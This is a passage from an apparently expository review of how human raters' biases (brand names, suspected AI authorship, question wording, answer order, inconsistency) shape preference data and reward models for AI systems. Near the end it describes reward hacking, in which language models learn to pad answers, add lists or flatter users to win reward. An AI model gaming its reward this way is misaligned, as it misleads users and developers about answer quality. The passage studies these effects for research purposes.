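It is also a poor guide to the size of the effect. Two chatbots lack personal sincerity and human effort about equally, so those mechanisms should mostly cancel out, but other associations would remain. A rater may have had good answers from one model for months, dislike another company's founder, or have read that a third model just topped a leaderboard. Her experience is reasonable evidence when she can't check an answer, but the founder's personality is irrelevant to almost anything she might judge. The leaderboard is weaker evidence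 than it looks if its voters were also influenced by reputation.

The design that Haverals and Martin used would work for brands. Raters would see the same two answers with no names, with the true model names and with the names swapped. Suppose a brand's name makes its answer win 54% of choices between equally good answers, about as often as the first-place model on Arena's leaderboard in August 2026 would beat the eighteenth. Swapping the names would then lower that same answer's share from 54% to 46%. With one choice per rater, an experiment would need a little over 600 raters under each arrangement for an 80% chance of detecting that shift.

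Arena avoids part of the problem by hiding the models' names, but a visitor who has used both models may still recognise one by its writing style.

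## Style as a clue to who made the output

A blind comparison hides the author's name, but raters can still guess who made an output from the way it looks or reads. People who see a lot of AI work learn what to expect of it, so a turn of phrase or a kind of lighting can lead them to think an output was made by AI. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (Dibia, 2026) quotes an Amazon customer who thought they recognised "ChatGPT's signature grammar" in the bestseller *The Coming Wave*, citing its em dashes and three-part sentences. Such a clue can change a rater's preference only if the rater notices it, associates it with AI and lets that belief, right or wrong, affect their judgement.

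Stylistic clues are harder to study than explicit labels. A researcher can swap the authors' names on two texts without changing either text, but removing a clue such as em dashes changes the text. If raters prefer the version without em dashes, they may have stopped suspecting AI, or they may like the new punctuation better.

### Recognisable pictures that people preferred

In *Human perception of art in the age of artificial intelligence*, Van Hees, Grootswagers and colleagues (2025) paired 50 lesser-known works by famous painters with 50 pictures in similar styles from OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2. In each pair, 127 people chose the picture they liked more. The researchers didn't mention AI to this group, and they mixed in 50 random pairs to disguise the comparison. They told another 137 people that a computer had generated one picture in each pair and asked them to pick it out.

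People preferred the AI pictures, choosing them at an average rate 0.48 standard deviations above 50%. If those rates follow a bell curve, about 68% of participants chose AI more often than not. The other group identified the AI pictures more often than chance, at an average rate 0.31 standard deviations above 50%. In pairs where people preferred the AI picture more often, the other group also tended to identify it more often (a correlation of 0.42, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.16 to 0.63). Adjusting for brightness, contrast and a measure of how varied the pixels were made almost no difference.

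Pictures that were easier to recognise as AI work were no less popular. Van Hees and colleagues suggest that the same visual features made them both appealing and recognisable. But people in the detection task may have guessed that the more attractive picture was the computer's. That guess would have been right more than half the time, because the AI pictures were more attractive overall, and most often in the pairs where AI was the clear favourite. Guessing this way would therefore produce both the detection rate and the correlation between popularity and detection, even if no one knew what AI art looks like.

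The people who chose their favourites had no particular reason to think about AI. Their choices show that they liked how these pictures looked, but they might have liked them less if they had thought AI made them. The comparison also favoured DALL·E 2, because the researchers removed its obvious failures, left out famous paintings and showed everything at 200 by 200 pixels, which hides the texture of real paint.

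### What viewers believe about unlabelled pictures

Grassini and Koivisto (2024), in *Understanding how personality traits, experiences, and attitudes shape negative bias*, asked 201 people both how much they liked each picture and whether they thought a person or an AI had made it. The AI pictures averaged 59.2 for liking and the human ones 47.3. Participants could not tell the two kinds apart. On a scale from 0 (most likely human) to 100 (most likely AI), they rated AI pictures 41.7 on average and human pictures 43.3. Yet the more strongly participants believed that a picture came from AI, the less they liked it, whatever its true source.

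People can prefer AI pictures and still dislike the pictures they think are AI-made, because their guesses are only weakly related to which pictures AI actually made. This dislike resembles the effect of labeling a picture as AI-made, but viewers' beliefs weren't randomly assigned, so the cause is unclear. A viewer may have liked a picture less because she suspected AI made it, or she may have attributed it to AI because she found it ugly.

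People don't always give higher ratings to work they believe a human made. In *Eyes can tell*, people looked at unlabelled paintings for 20 seconds each while the researchers tracked their gaze. They looked 331 milliseconds longer at the paintings they classified as human, which is less than 2% of the viewing time, and did not rate them significantly higher. They correctly classified 68% of the human paintings but only 43% of the AI ones.

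### Poems that seemed too difficult to be human

An experiment with the older chatbot ChatGPT-3.5 suggests that readers can notice a real difference between human and AI writing but mistake which is which. For *AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry*, Porter and Machery (2024) recruited 1,634 people who were not poetry experts. Each read five poems by a famous poet and five that ChatGPT had written in that poet's style, according to Smithsonian magazine. The poets included Shakespeare, Emily Dickinson and T. S. Eliot.

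Porter and Machery report that readers correctly identified whether a poem was by an AI or a human poet 46.6% of the time. Over 16,340 judgements, that is too far below 50% to be plausibly explained by guessing. The five poems readers were least likely to judge human-written were all by human poets, according to Nature Asia's summary of the paper (2024). Readers also rated the AI poems higher than the human ones for qualities such as rhythm and beauty.

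Porter and Machery think the AI poems were simpler and so easier for non-experts to understand. In their view, readers liked the AI poems for that reason, took their simplicity as a sign of human authorship, and mistook the complexity of the human-written poems for machine-made incoherence. If so, ease of reading affected both liking and beliefs about authorship. But they did not compare simpler and more complex versions of the same poem, and readers may also have assumed that humans wrote the poems they liked.

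Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, titled his reply *ChatGPT's Poetry is Incompetent and Banal* (2024). He could be right about the quality of the AI poems even though readers preferred them, because a banal poem is often easier to follow than a good one. PsyPost notes that ChatGPT was imitating the poets, which probably made its poems resemble theirs. Readers might have found ChatGPT's usual style easier to identify.

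### Expert and general readers

Experts may respond differently to the same features. For *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026), Chakrabarty and Dhillon hired 28 writers, nearly all from American graduate programmes in creative writing, to imitate 50 well-known authors in passages of 200 to 450 words. The researchers gave GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro the same instructions and sample extracts, and also fine-tuned GPT-4o on the books of each of 30 living authors. The 28 writers, who served as expert judges, and 131 general readers then compared passages without knowing who or what had written them. No writer judged their own work. The table shows the percentage of pairs in which most judges thought the AI passage was better written.

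| | Prompted models | Fine-tuned GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 17.3% | 62.2% |
| General readers | 56.0% | 68.9% |

Each percentage counts majority verdicts, which make the individual judgements look more one-sided than they were. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, analyse individual choices from the same project, with 516 general readers. Their figures imply that individual experts chose the prompted models' passage about 27% of the time.

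There is some evidence that the experts disliked these passages because they could tell that AI had written them. An AI detector called Pangram identified 97% of the prompted passages as AI-generated but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones, and the experts' dislike also disappeared with fine-tuning. For the prompted models, the odds that an expert would choose a passage for its quality were about 7.5 times as high at a detector score of 0 as at a score of 1.

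That last result adds less evidence than it seems to. Pangram never labeled a human passage as AI, so its score closely tracks whether a person or an AI wrote each passage. When Chakrabarty and colleagues ignored the score and compared AI passages with human ones, the odds fell by a factor of about 7.7. The two analyses therefore largely measure the same preference for human writing.

The detector is also software, so its score doesn't measure whether the experts suspected AI, and an expert can dislike a cliché without wondering who wrote it. The density of clichés accounted for 16.4% of the relationship between the detector's score and the experts' choices, and three measured features of style together accounted for 25.4%. Suspicion of AI may explain some of the rest, but so may weak imagery or a dull rhythm. Fine-tuning removed many stylistic habits at once and probably improved the writing,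 so the experts' preferences could have changed because they suspected AI less or because the writing was better. Asking a second group of experts to guess who wrote each passage would show whether the passages they recognised as AI output were also the ones the first group rejected.

In later interviews with 21 of the writers, several were shocked to learn they had preferred AI passages. One said she had thought she was better at spotting AI writing. Experts therefore did not always recognise AI writing, but the interviews covered pairs in which the AI passage had won, so they provide little evidence about the passages experts rejected.

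Chakrabarty and Dhillon found that general readers did not penalise detectable AI writing at all. These readers mostly praised passages for flowing well or being easy to follow, while experts discussed the narrator's perspective, the characters' motives and particular images. One general reader complained about the "unbearably long" sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace, who was known for long sentences. Perhaps occasional readers of fiction find stock phrases easy to read, while people who read fiction for a living are tired of them. That would fit the way liking rises and then falls with repeated exposure, but the experiment didn't measure what the judges had read before.

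A developer's choice of raters could therefore reverse what a model learns. Training on these experts' choices would push it away from the prompted models' style, while training on the general readers' choices would push it slightly towards that style. The general readers also agreed little with one another about quality, scoring 0.08 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, compared with 0.41 for the experts.

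### Suspicion in book reviews

Outside experiments, readers often have to decide for themselves whether AI was involved. In early 2026, Dibia collected 863 one- to three-star Amazon reviews of books from bestseller lists in eight categories. A language model scored each review from 1 to 10 on how prominent several complaints were, including the suspicion that AI had written the book. That suspicion scored at least 5 in 38 reviews (4.4%).

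These 38 reviews complained more than the others about shallow content (by 0.90 standard deviations) and poor presentation (0.78), and less about matters such as misleading titles. If a suspicious review were paired at random with one of the others, it would have the stronger complaint about shallow content roughly three times in four, counting ties as half. Some of this overlap is unavoidable, because a reviewer who calls a book generic and therefore AI-written is making both complaints at once. Two of the 38 reviews turned out not to accuse AI of anything.

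One explanation is that readers judge a work more harshly once they suspect AI wrote it. For example, a reader might notice a few em dashes in the first chapter of a book, decide that a chatbot wrote it, and read the rest less charitably. This is plausible because experiments with explicit labels show that beliefs about authorship can lower ratings of an unchanged work.

Reviewers may instead suspect AI because a book disappointed them. Two reviewers blamed ChatGPT for books from 2018 and 2019, before it existed, so something other than its writing must have prompted them. Dibia also found that in reviews that complained strongly about shallow content, reviewers blamed AI 13.0% of the time when the book was in an AI category, and 4.4% of the time when the category was neither technical nor about AI. Reading about AI may make reviewers more likely to think of it as the explanation. But there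 were only about 16 accusations in one group and 6 in the other, and books about AI may also be more likely to contain AI text.

Some of the accused books may be both AI-generated and bad. One reviewer of a gardening guide complained that its author didn't exist and that its photographs showed the wrong plants. Self-published books also attracted more suspicion than those from established publishers, which would make sense if more of them contain AI text. The sample probably leaves out readers who suspected AI but enjoyed the book, since they would have given it four or five stars, so it can't show how often suspicion does no harm.

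### An experiment to separate suspicion from disappointment

To test whether suspicion lowers judgements, a researcher could prepare two versions of several book chapters, one with the features readers associate with AI and one without, and keep the facts and examples the same. She would tell a random half of the readers that a person wrote every chapter, and the other half that AI wrote some of them. Suppose these were the average ratings from 1 to 7:

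| | Told a person wrote every chapter | Told AI wrote some chapters |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI-like features | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| With AI-like features | 4.8 | 4.2 |

The features lower the rating by 0.2 even when readers have been given no reason to suspect AI, so some readers dislike the style itself. When AI is a possibility, the features lower the rating by 0.8. The extra 0.6 is the effect of treating the style as a clue to authorship. An equal drop in both columns would give no sign that suspicion mattered. The researcher should collect the ratings before asking who wrote the chapters, because that question would make everyone think about AI. She would also have to check that readers believed what she told them.

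A second experiment could test whether disappointment prompts suspicion by changing what readers expect from a chapter while keeping its text the same. Two groups would read the same introductory chapter, one expecting an advanced guide and the other a beginner's introduction. If the first group was more disappointed and more often thought AI had written the chapter, the extra suspicion could not have come from the text. Making the chapter worse would not allow this conclusion, because readers may reasonably treat shallow content as evidence of AI. Disappointment and suspicion could also reinforce each other, since a disappointed reader who starts to suspect AI might then find even more to dislike.

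### Clues that change over time

Clues to AI authorship go out of date as models change. *Can human intelligence safeguard against artificial intelligence?* reports that people could identify the output of early models but often do no better than chance with newer ones, sometimes while very certain. Readers also disagree about what the clues are. Porter and Machery's readers apparently took difficulty as a sign of AI, whereas some Amazon reviewers pointed to formulaic prose. Dibia cites an experiment in which frequent users of language models treated perfect grammar as a sign of AI, but some of the Amazon reviewers treated bad grammar as one. These people read different kinds of text from different models, so the contrast doesn't prove that associations have changed over time.

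None of these experiments followed the same raters for years, so they don't show how preferences change as people see more AI work. Raters may get better at recognising its patterns and tire of features they once liked for being clear. Or they may get used to AI work and stop caring who made it. If developers train models to avoid their best-known patterns, raters who still rely on those patterns could also end up mainly mistaking human writing for AI output.

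It is also unclear how much this matters when a rater knows both answers come from AI, although an AI-like style could still remind her of bad answers she has seen.

If associations do change, preference data from different years will not measure the same thing. Suppose headings add 0.2 to an answer's Bradley–Terry score in 2023 and subtract 0.2 in 2026. An answer with headings would beat an equally good one without them 55% of the time in 2023 and 45% of the time in 2026. A reward model trained on equal amounts of data from both years would give headings no weight, even though they affected raters' choices in both years. A model trained only on the 2023 data would reward headings, which raters in 2026 dislike. Researchers would also need to update any statistical adjustment for style.

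Developers could check for such changes by asking new raters to judge the same set of old answer pairs every year. They would have to recruit the raters in the same way and keep the instructions and layout unchanged. A steady shift in the choices would then point to a change in the raters.

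## Wording of the question, rating format and order

A yearly re-test of old answer pairs works only if the instructions and layout stay the same, because changing the question can change people's responses even when the people and the outputs haven't changed. Political scientists and psychologists have studied this effect in surveys and gambling experiments since the 1960s. Researchers have only recently started looking for it in ratings of AI outputs.

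### Answers without a settled preference

A non-attitude is an answer from someone who holds no view on the question. The idea comes from the political scientist Philip Converse (1964), who compared the answers the same Americans gave to the same policy questions at different times. On several issues the correlation was so low that many people seemed to be answering almost at random. Christopher Achen objected in 1975 that vague questions could produce the same instability in people who did have views. But people with no view may still answer, for example to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that the pattern of answers changes dramatically when a survey adds an "I don't know" option.

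A constructed preference is one that a person forms when asked, from whatever considerations stand out at that moment. The psychologist Paul Slovic named the idea in "The Construction of Preference" (1995), but some of the best evidence for it came from gambling experiments that he and Sarah Lichtenstein published in 1971. Participants often chose one bet over another and then put a higher price on the bet they had turned down.

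Suppose one bet offers a 90% chance of $10 and another offers a 10% chance of $90. Both are worth $9 on average. A woman picks the likely win when she has to choose between them, but when asked for the lowest price at which she would sell each bet, she says $8 for the likely win and $15 for the long shot. If she owns the long shot, she will agree to swap it for a trader's likely win, and then to sell him the likely win for $8. She ends up with $8 in place of a bet she would not have sold for less than $15.

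If a person chooses one of two bets but puts a higher price on the other, at least one of her answers misreports any fixed ranking she had of them. Lichtenstein and Slovic proposed that people naming a price start from the size of the prize and don't adjust enough for the odds, while people choosing between the bets give more weight to the chance of winning.

Wording can have a similar effect. In 1981, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600. When the researchers described the outcomes as lives saved, 72% chose to save 200 people for certain over a one-in-three chance of saving all 600. When they described the outcomes as deaths, only 22% chose the same certain outcome, now worded as 400 people dying. Psychologists call this a framing effect. Reward models show a similar effect when a prompt asks for the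 "worst" thing instead of the "best".

### Different scores for the same reply

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for non-attitudes and constructed preferences in PRISM, a 2024 dataset in which people scored chatbot replies on a 100-point scale. They found 683 pairs of nearly identical prompts where the same person had scored both replies. In 136 of those pairs (19.9%), the scores differed by 15 points or more. One rater gave the same exchange, "Hello" followed by "Hi there! How can I help you today?", scores of 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

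Similar prompts don't always get the same reply, though. Only 65 of the 136 pairs had identical replies, and in only 44 of those did both replies come from the same model. In most of the others, the rater had scored two different replies to the same prompt and may have had good reason to score them differently. An appendix to the paper covers far more pairs at the same similarity threshold, and 24,138 of those 43,933 pairs (54.9%) were inconsistent. That rate stays between 54% and 55% whether the prompts are only loosely similar or identical, so differences between prompts apparently matter little. But we can't tell from the rate whether the raters' judgments were unstable or the raters scored replies differently because the replies were different.

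Ghafouri and colleagues then sorted the 44 strictest cases into four types. For each case, they considered the kind of content, the quality of the reply, the pattern of the scores, whether reasonable criteria could conflict, and whether anyone could plausibly hold a stable preference about it.

| Type | Cases | Example | Suggested treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | The greeting scored 10, 50 and 100 | Exclude or give less weight |
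| Constructed preference | 14 | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model, scored 87 and 54 | Improve the question and interpret with caution |
| Measurement artefact | 4 | A reply that only repeated the prompt, scored 47 and 1 | Fix the task or screen the raters |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 | A reply agreeing that nobody who leads an insurrection can be a good person, scored 63 and 85 | Use for training |

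A rater could reasonably find the reply about Kanye West balanced one day and evasive another. A high score for a reply that merely repeats the prompt suggests that the rater didn't read the reply or misunderstood the task.

The 25 non-attitudes make up 57% of the 44 cases, but their share of all ratings is unknown. The sample includes only inconsistent cases, and Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that they can't calculate a rate without knowing how many identical replies got consistent scores. The cases also aren't independent, since the three scores for the greeting alone could make three pairs.

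The researchers classified all 18 cases with generic content, such as greetings and thanks, as non-attitudes, and the paper presents this as evidence that the categories are meaningful. The evidence is weak because the method nearly guaranteed the result. The researchers had already decided that a stable preference about a greeting was implausible, and they used that judgement to classify the cases.

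They may also have underestimated how much of the conversation raters were responding to. In another supposed non-attitude, a rater thanked the chatbot for its advice in two conversations and scored the same "You're welcome" reply 100 in one and 50 in the other. PRISM's raters scored replies during whole conversations, so this rater may have been scoring the advice. That would explain the different scores, since the conversations differed before the final exchange.

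### The same request in different words

To study framing effects, Ghafouri and colleagues used PluriHarms, in which 100 people rated from 0 to 100 how harmful it would be for an AI to answer various prompts. These ratings concern requests rather than outputs, but developers use similar ratings to decide what a model should refuse. The researchers found seven pairs of similar prompts and judged three of the pairs equivalent.

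| Equivalent pair | Average for first wording | Average for second wording | Raters more than 30 points apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls | 79.6 | 64.7 | 24.2% |
| Looking for security weaknesses in an app | 48.2 | 49.3 | 22.2% |
| The education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 | 6.2 | 5.0% |

Across the three pairs, the two ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of the 281 comparisons. One person rated one of the two reactor prompts 100 and the other 0.

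The averages show whether raters moved in the same direction, which the 16.7% does not. If one wording of a request sounds more alarming, most raters should move in the same direction and the average should change. This happened with the reactor prompts, where the average fell by 15 points. With the security prompts, more than a fifth of raters changed their ratings substantially, but the averages were almost equal, so neither wording made the request seem more harmful overall. The increases and decreases roughly cancelled out, either because those raters were inconsistent or because they disagreed about which wording was worse.

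The prompts may not be fully equivalent. One security prompt asks how a researcher would find weaknesses "without exploiting them", while the other asks for detailed steps. A careful rater could think the second is riskier. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that any difference in wording might be meaningful. One researcher made all the judgements about which pairs were equivalent.

The paper also reports that ratings differed by at least 15 points in 240 of the 673 comparisons (35.7%) across all seven pairs. That figure overstates inconsistency, because about two-thirds of the 240 came from the other four pairs, in which the researchers thought one prompt was more harmful. For those pairs, a better sign of inconsistency is a rater scoring the less harmful prompt as more harmful, which happened in 7.9% of comparisons. For example, one person gave 100 to a request for a story about children tormenting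 a cat and 6 to a more graphic version.

### Dropping inconsistent raters

Unstable ratings would do little damage if they cancelled out. To test whether they do, Ghafouri and colleagues gave each PluriHarms rater an inconsistency ratio for each theme, such as self-harm or privacy:

inconsistency ratio = variance of her scores within the theme / average variance of random sets of her scores

A ratio near 1 means a rater's scores vary as much within a theme as they do across prompts picked at random. Most raters had ratios below 1. The more consistent half gave harm ratings 13.2 points higher on average than the less consistent half, so the inconsistent raters were also more permissive. According to the paper, filtering out inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts.

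But the ratio may penalise people for making distinctions. Suppose one rater gives five prompts about self-harm scores between 90 and 95, while another gives 10 to a question about recognising warning signs and 95 to a request for methods. The second rater will usually have the higher ratio, though she may be more careful. Dividing by the variance of random sets adjusts for how widely each person uses the scale, but not for real differences between prompts on the same theme. The permissive raters might therefore include people who noticed that some prompts in an alarming category were harmless.

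The 18.6% is also hard to interpret. It comes from a simulation that repeatedly drew five raters and took a majority vote. Compared with drawing from all raters, the majority verdict flipped on 17 prompts when raters came only from the consistent half, and on 11 when they came only from the inconsistent half. Seventeen would be 18.6% of about 91 prompts, and the combined 28 would be 18.6% of about 150, so the figure could describe the first filter alone or both together. Some verdicts would probably flip after removing any half of the raters, because panels of five are small. Removing random halves would show how many of the flips are related to inconsistency. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering raters this way would produce better reward models.

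### Inattention and weak preferences

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that inattention doesn't explain the inconsistent ratings, because inconsistency persists among people who pass attention checks and rate clear cases consistently, and because it varies with the wording and type of content. This is a good answer to the suggestion that a few people clicked through the whole task, but it is less convincing about brief lapses. A conscientious rater could easily stop paying attention when she gets to "Hi there! How can I help you today?", and this would also make inconsistency more common for generic content.

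Another objection is that choices can vary and still be useful. In random-utility models, which include Bradley–Terry, a person's liking for each option fluctuates from one occasion to the next. If she would choose answer A in 75% of contexts, she has a weak preference for A, which corresponds to a gap of 1.1 between the two answers' scores. A developer can reasonably train on that preference. Ghafouri and colleagues agree that this is often the right way to treat constructed preferences, but they are concerned that the same percentage can arise in other ways.

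Two raters can each choose output A 75% of the time for different reasons. One considers whether the user wants reassurance or detail. The other always chooses A when it appears second and picks at random when it appears first. A model should learn only from the first rater's reasons.

Pure non-attitudes do less harm than effects of wording or order, at least in large datasets. Suppose 80% of raters with a view prefer A, but a fifth of all choices are coin flips. A's share falls to 74% and the gap between the scores shrinks from 1.39 to 1.05, but A still scores higher. The developer needs more data and will underestimate how much people prefer A. An effect of wording or order won't shrink with more data, because it pushes choices in the same direction each time.

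Ghafouri and colleagues accept that developers could add parameters to their models to account for unreliable raters or difficult items, but argue that each type of response needs its own treatment. When a question is ambiguous, rewriting it helps more than estimating how noisy the answers are.

### Scores and forced choices

Lichtenstein and Slovic's reversals suggest that scoring outputs and choosing between them could also give different results. Oliver Jacobs and three co-authors found such a difference with human and AI art in *Comparative Designs Reveal Preferences for Human-Generated Rather Than AI-Generated art*. People tended to like and value human art more when they had to choose, but ratings did not reliably show this preference.

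Jacobs and his co-authors think the rating scale may not have been sensitive enough. Someone who likes a human picture slightly more than an AI picture might give both a 5 out of 7, then choose the human one every time.

The two formats may also produce different preferences. Someone who sees two pictures together can notice contrasts she would have missed looking at one, and base her preference on them. To test this, researchers could ask people to score both pictures while they are side by side. If the scores then favoured human art, the preference would come from seeing the pictures together rather than from having to choose between them.

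The abstract doesn't mention whether people knew which pictures came from AI. If they knew, the side-by-side format may have made authorship hard to ignore, but if they didn't, they were responding to how the pictures looked. In the experiment by van Hees and colleagues, people preferred the AI pictures when they had to choose and nobody had mentioned AI, so forced choices don't always favour human art.

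Scores and choices seem to agree quite well for chatbot answers. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) compared helpfulness scores on a five-point scale with preferences between the same answers and found a correlation of 0.90. When two answers had equal scores, annotators still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of pairs. The paper takes this as evidence that comparisons can detect finer differences than scores. In the other 54.5% of equally scored pairs, annotators had no consistent preference, but a forced choice would still have produced a winner.

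Raters often decline to choose when the rating format lets them. In *PARIKSHA* (2024), a study of model evaluation in several languages, human annotators picked a winner in only 53% of the pairs where they had marked both answers as containing made-up material. Choosing between two flawed answers can be sensible if one is less wrong. But if the interface had required a choice, the other 47% would also have been recorded as preferences, with nothing to distinguish them from the rest.

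### The screen, the training and the question

An interface can also change what people consider when they compare two options. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tested this with a simple driving game. They taught all participants the scoring rules, then showed them pairs of short routes and asked which was better. Because everyone knew what earned points, differences between groups should reflect how participants used that knowledge to choose.

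Suppose a vehicle loses a point for each move, gains a point for each coin and gains 50 for reaching its destination, which is five moves away. Routes A and B each take three moves. Route A collects two coins and ends six moves from the destination, while Route B collects nothing and ends two moves away. Route A has the better score so far, −1 against −3. But with no more coins to collect, the best possible final score is 43 from A and 45 from B. Someone who judges by points already earned, which the researchers call partial return, should choose A. Route B is the better choice under a rule based on regret, which is how far a route falls short of the best possible play.

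They tried three ways to move people towards one rule or the other. Some participants saw the relevant numbers on the screen but were not told to use them. Others learned to calculate the numbers and practised with feedback. For a third group, only the question changed. Instead of "Which path do you prefer?", it asked which path had "better immediate outcomes" or which reflected "better decision-making". The table shows the percentage of choices that matched each rule.

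| Change | Score so far: control | Score so far: after change | Regret: control | Regret: after change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers on the screen | 48.6% | 75.3% | 55.9% | 75.8% |
| Training | 53.7% | 75.5% | 68.8% | 75.4% |
| Training, then a new game | 60.0% | 86.3% | 72.9% | 72.6% |
| Question only | 54.8% | 65.2% | 69.9% | 68.7% |

Showing numbers on the screen had a large effect under both rules. Training worked in the original game, but only training in the simpler rule carried over to a new one. People who had learned the regret rule found it harder to focus and to work out the answer. Asking about immediate outcomes raised agreement with the simpler rule by about ten points, while asking about decision-making made no clear difference. In a version of the game with tunnels that moved the vehicle at random, changing the question had no clear effect on agreement with the intended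 rule.

Each group had about 40 people in the first experiment, 10 in the training experiments and nine in the main question experiment. In a group of nine, the average would rise by ten points if two people went from following a rule 55% of the time to always following it. Trained participants also saw a new question, such as which path had the highest "score so far", so the training results combine the effects of the training and the new question.

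Participants didn't need to agree with a rule to follow it. On a scale from 1 (always disagreed) to 7 (always agreed), those who had learned to judge by the score so far rated their agreement with that rule at 4.2 on average, but still followed it in three-quarters of their choices. Those who had learned the regret rule rated their agreement with it at 6.3. A company that trains annotators to apply its guidelines could likewise get very consistent data that reflects the guidelines more closely than it reflects the annotators' own views.

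These results differ from a framing effect, in which people respond differently to two descriptions of the same outcome. Saving 200 of 600 people and letting 400 die are the same outcome, so a change of mind between them is hard to defend. But a sensible person can give different answers to "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" and "Which path do you prefer?" because they are different questions. It would be the developer's mistake if a model learned from answers to the first question as though they were answers to the second.

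The experiment involved vehicles on a grid, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues point out that the difference between their rules mostly disappears when raters judge a single chatbot reply. It would matter more for long conversations or tasks with many steps, where an answer can look good now but lead to a bad outcome later. They also cite experiments in which people changed their answers when they learned that the answers would train an AI system, sometimes overriding their own judgement to teach it a norm. So even a truthful sentence telling raters how a company will use their answers can change those answers.

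### Which answer comes first

In pairwise comparisons, the annotators for *HelpSteer2-Preference* favoured the second response by 5.1 percentage points, or 52.6% to 47.4% if there were no ties. The paper suggests that the response people read last may make a stronger impression. It also suggests that stronger models may have supplied more of the second responses, in which case annotators would have been right to prefer them.

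An overall bias doesn't show how many raters share it. To look for differences between raters, *Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators* (2023) had crowdworkers judge 15 pairs of outputs and then the same pairs in reverse order, so an order effect can be calculated for each worker.

*PARIKSHA* also repeated a random 10% of comparisons with the two options swapped, and the human verdict stayed the same more than 90% of the time on average. This limits how much order could have mattered, because a verdict that depends on position should change when the options are swapped. Some of the changed verdicts will have come from people changing their minds or clicking carelessly. Someone who chooses at random is as likely to pick the first position twice as the second position twice, so if raters picked one position twice more often than the other, that would suggest a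 real order effect.

The Bradley–Terry model can include order directly, as *DIAL* (2026) notes:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(score of A − score of B + order effect)))

The order effect is positive when A is in the favoured position and negative when B is. A split of 52.6% to 47.4% between equally good answers corresponds to an effect of about 0.1. If A's score is 1 higher than B's, raters would choose A 75% of the time in the favoured position and 71% in the other. With random order, these average 73%, the same as with no order effect. An effect this small is therefore almost harmless as long as the developer randomises the order. If one model's answers always come second, the advantage of that position is counted as part of the model's quality.

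### Asking the same person again

Repeating a comparison can also help explain why raters disagree with each other. The InstructGPT raters agreed on about 73% of pairs, which could mean that they were careless or that they wanted different things. Suppose each rater would give the same verdict 90% of the time if asked again. Two raters with the same underlying preference would then agree about 90% of the time, and two with opposite preferences about 10% of the time. To get an overall rate of 73%, their underlying preferences would have to differ on roughly a fifth of pairs, so careless errors alone could not explain the disagreement. The 90% comes from *PARIKSHA*, which used different people and a different task, so this calculation only illustrates what a repeat test could reveal.

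Such tests are fairly cheap. In an example from Ghafouri and colleagues, 500 repeated items at 50 cents each add $250 to a $5,000 project. They recommend repeating 5% to 8% of each person's items, with at least 20 others in between so that people don't just remember their first answer. Each person needs at least 15 to 20 repeats for a reliable estimate. Ghafouri and colleagues also recommend an "unsure" option for people with no preference.

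A rater can pass every repeat test and still be answering a different question from the one the developer had in mind. One person may take "helpful" to mean informative, and another emotionally supportive. Each could repeat their own verdicts every time, and a developer might mistake their different definitions for different values. Interviews with raters can reveal the difference, as can separate questions about whether an answer is accurate, complete and kind.

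## Surface features in reward models and leaderboards

A rater who always picks the longer answer will pass any test of whether she makes the same choice twice, and a reward model trained on her choices will score longer answers higher. Length, lists, emojis, technical vocabulary and compliments to the user are surface features, which a reader can notice without checking whether the answer is right. They often accompany good answers and sometimes help make them good. But a reward model can score answers higher for the feature itself, and a language model trained with those scores can learn to produce the feature whether or not it helps.

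### From a small preference to a rule

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,500 comparisons from Skywork, a collection of preference data that developers have used for many openly available reward models. When only one of the two answers was a list, raters chose it 65.5% of the time.

In the Bradley–Terry model, a 65.5% preference for lists corresponds to a score gap of 0.64. If the lists had no other advantage, a reward model that learned this preference exactly would score any answer 0.64 higher as a list than as prose. A developer who used these scores to choose between two otherwise equal answers would get the list every time, even though raters chose prose in about a third of the pairs.

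Reinforcement learning also magnifies the preference. If a language model initially uses lists in 30% of its responses to some kind of request, the optimal model under a KL penalty with β = 0.2 would use them in 91%.

A language model can exploit length further than list formatting, because it can keep lengthening an answer after turning it into a list. Raters may have preferred longer answers because they contained more advice. During training, the language model can earn the same reward by repeating itself, which researchers call reward hacking. The reward model may have been trained on too few padded answers to score them correctly.

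Earlier researchers, mostly in 2023 and 2024, had found that preference labels tend to favour longer answers and that reward models favour lists and emojis. They usually studied one feature at a time and did not establish how much of each preference came from the raters.

### Rewriting an answer to change one feature

Bharadwaj and colleagues tested five features on both reward models and people: length, structure (such as list formatting), jargon, flattery and vagueness. Flattery here means agreeing with the user or praising the question, and vagueness means making many general claims instead of a few specific ones.

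Comparing existing answers is a poor way to test these features, because an answer with a list may also contain better advice than the prose answer it beat. The researchers therefore had GPT-4o write an answer, rewrite it to add one feature, and then rewrite that version to remove the feature. They compared the second version with the third because both had been rewritten, so accidental changes from rewriting should affect both.

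They collected about 100 questions for each feature. The flattery questions expressed an opinion, such as one asking whether modern art is just lazy compared with classical techniques. Most of the vagueness questions were about research on language technology, where a reader would normally want specifics. Three people judged each pair of responses, and the majority's choice was used. Four reward models trained on Skywork data scored the same pairs.

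On average across the five features, the reward models' preferences differed from the human majority's in 39.4% of evaluations. The rate was 12.6% for structure (the lowest), 40.6% for flattery, and over 50% for jargon and vagueness.

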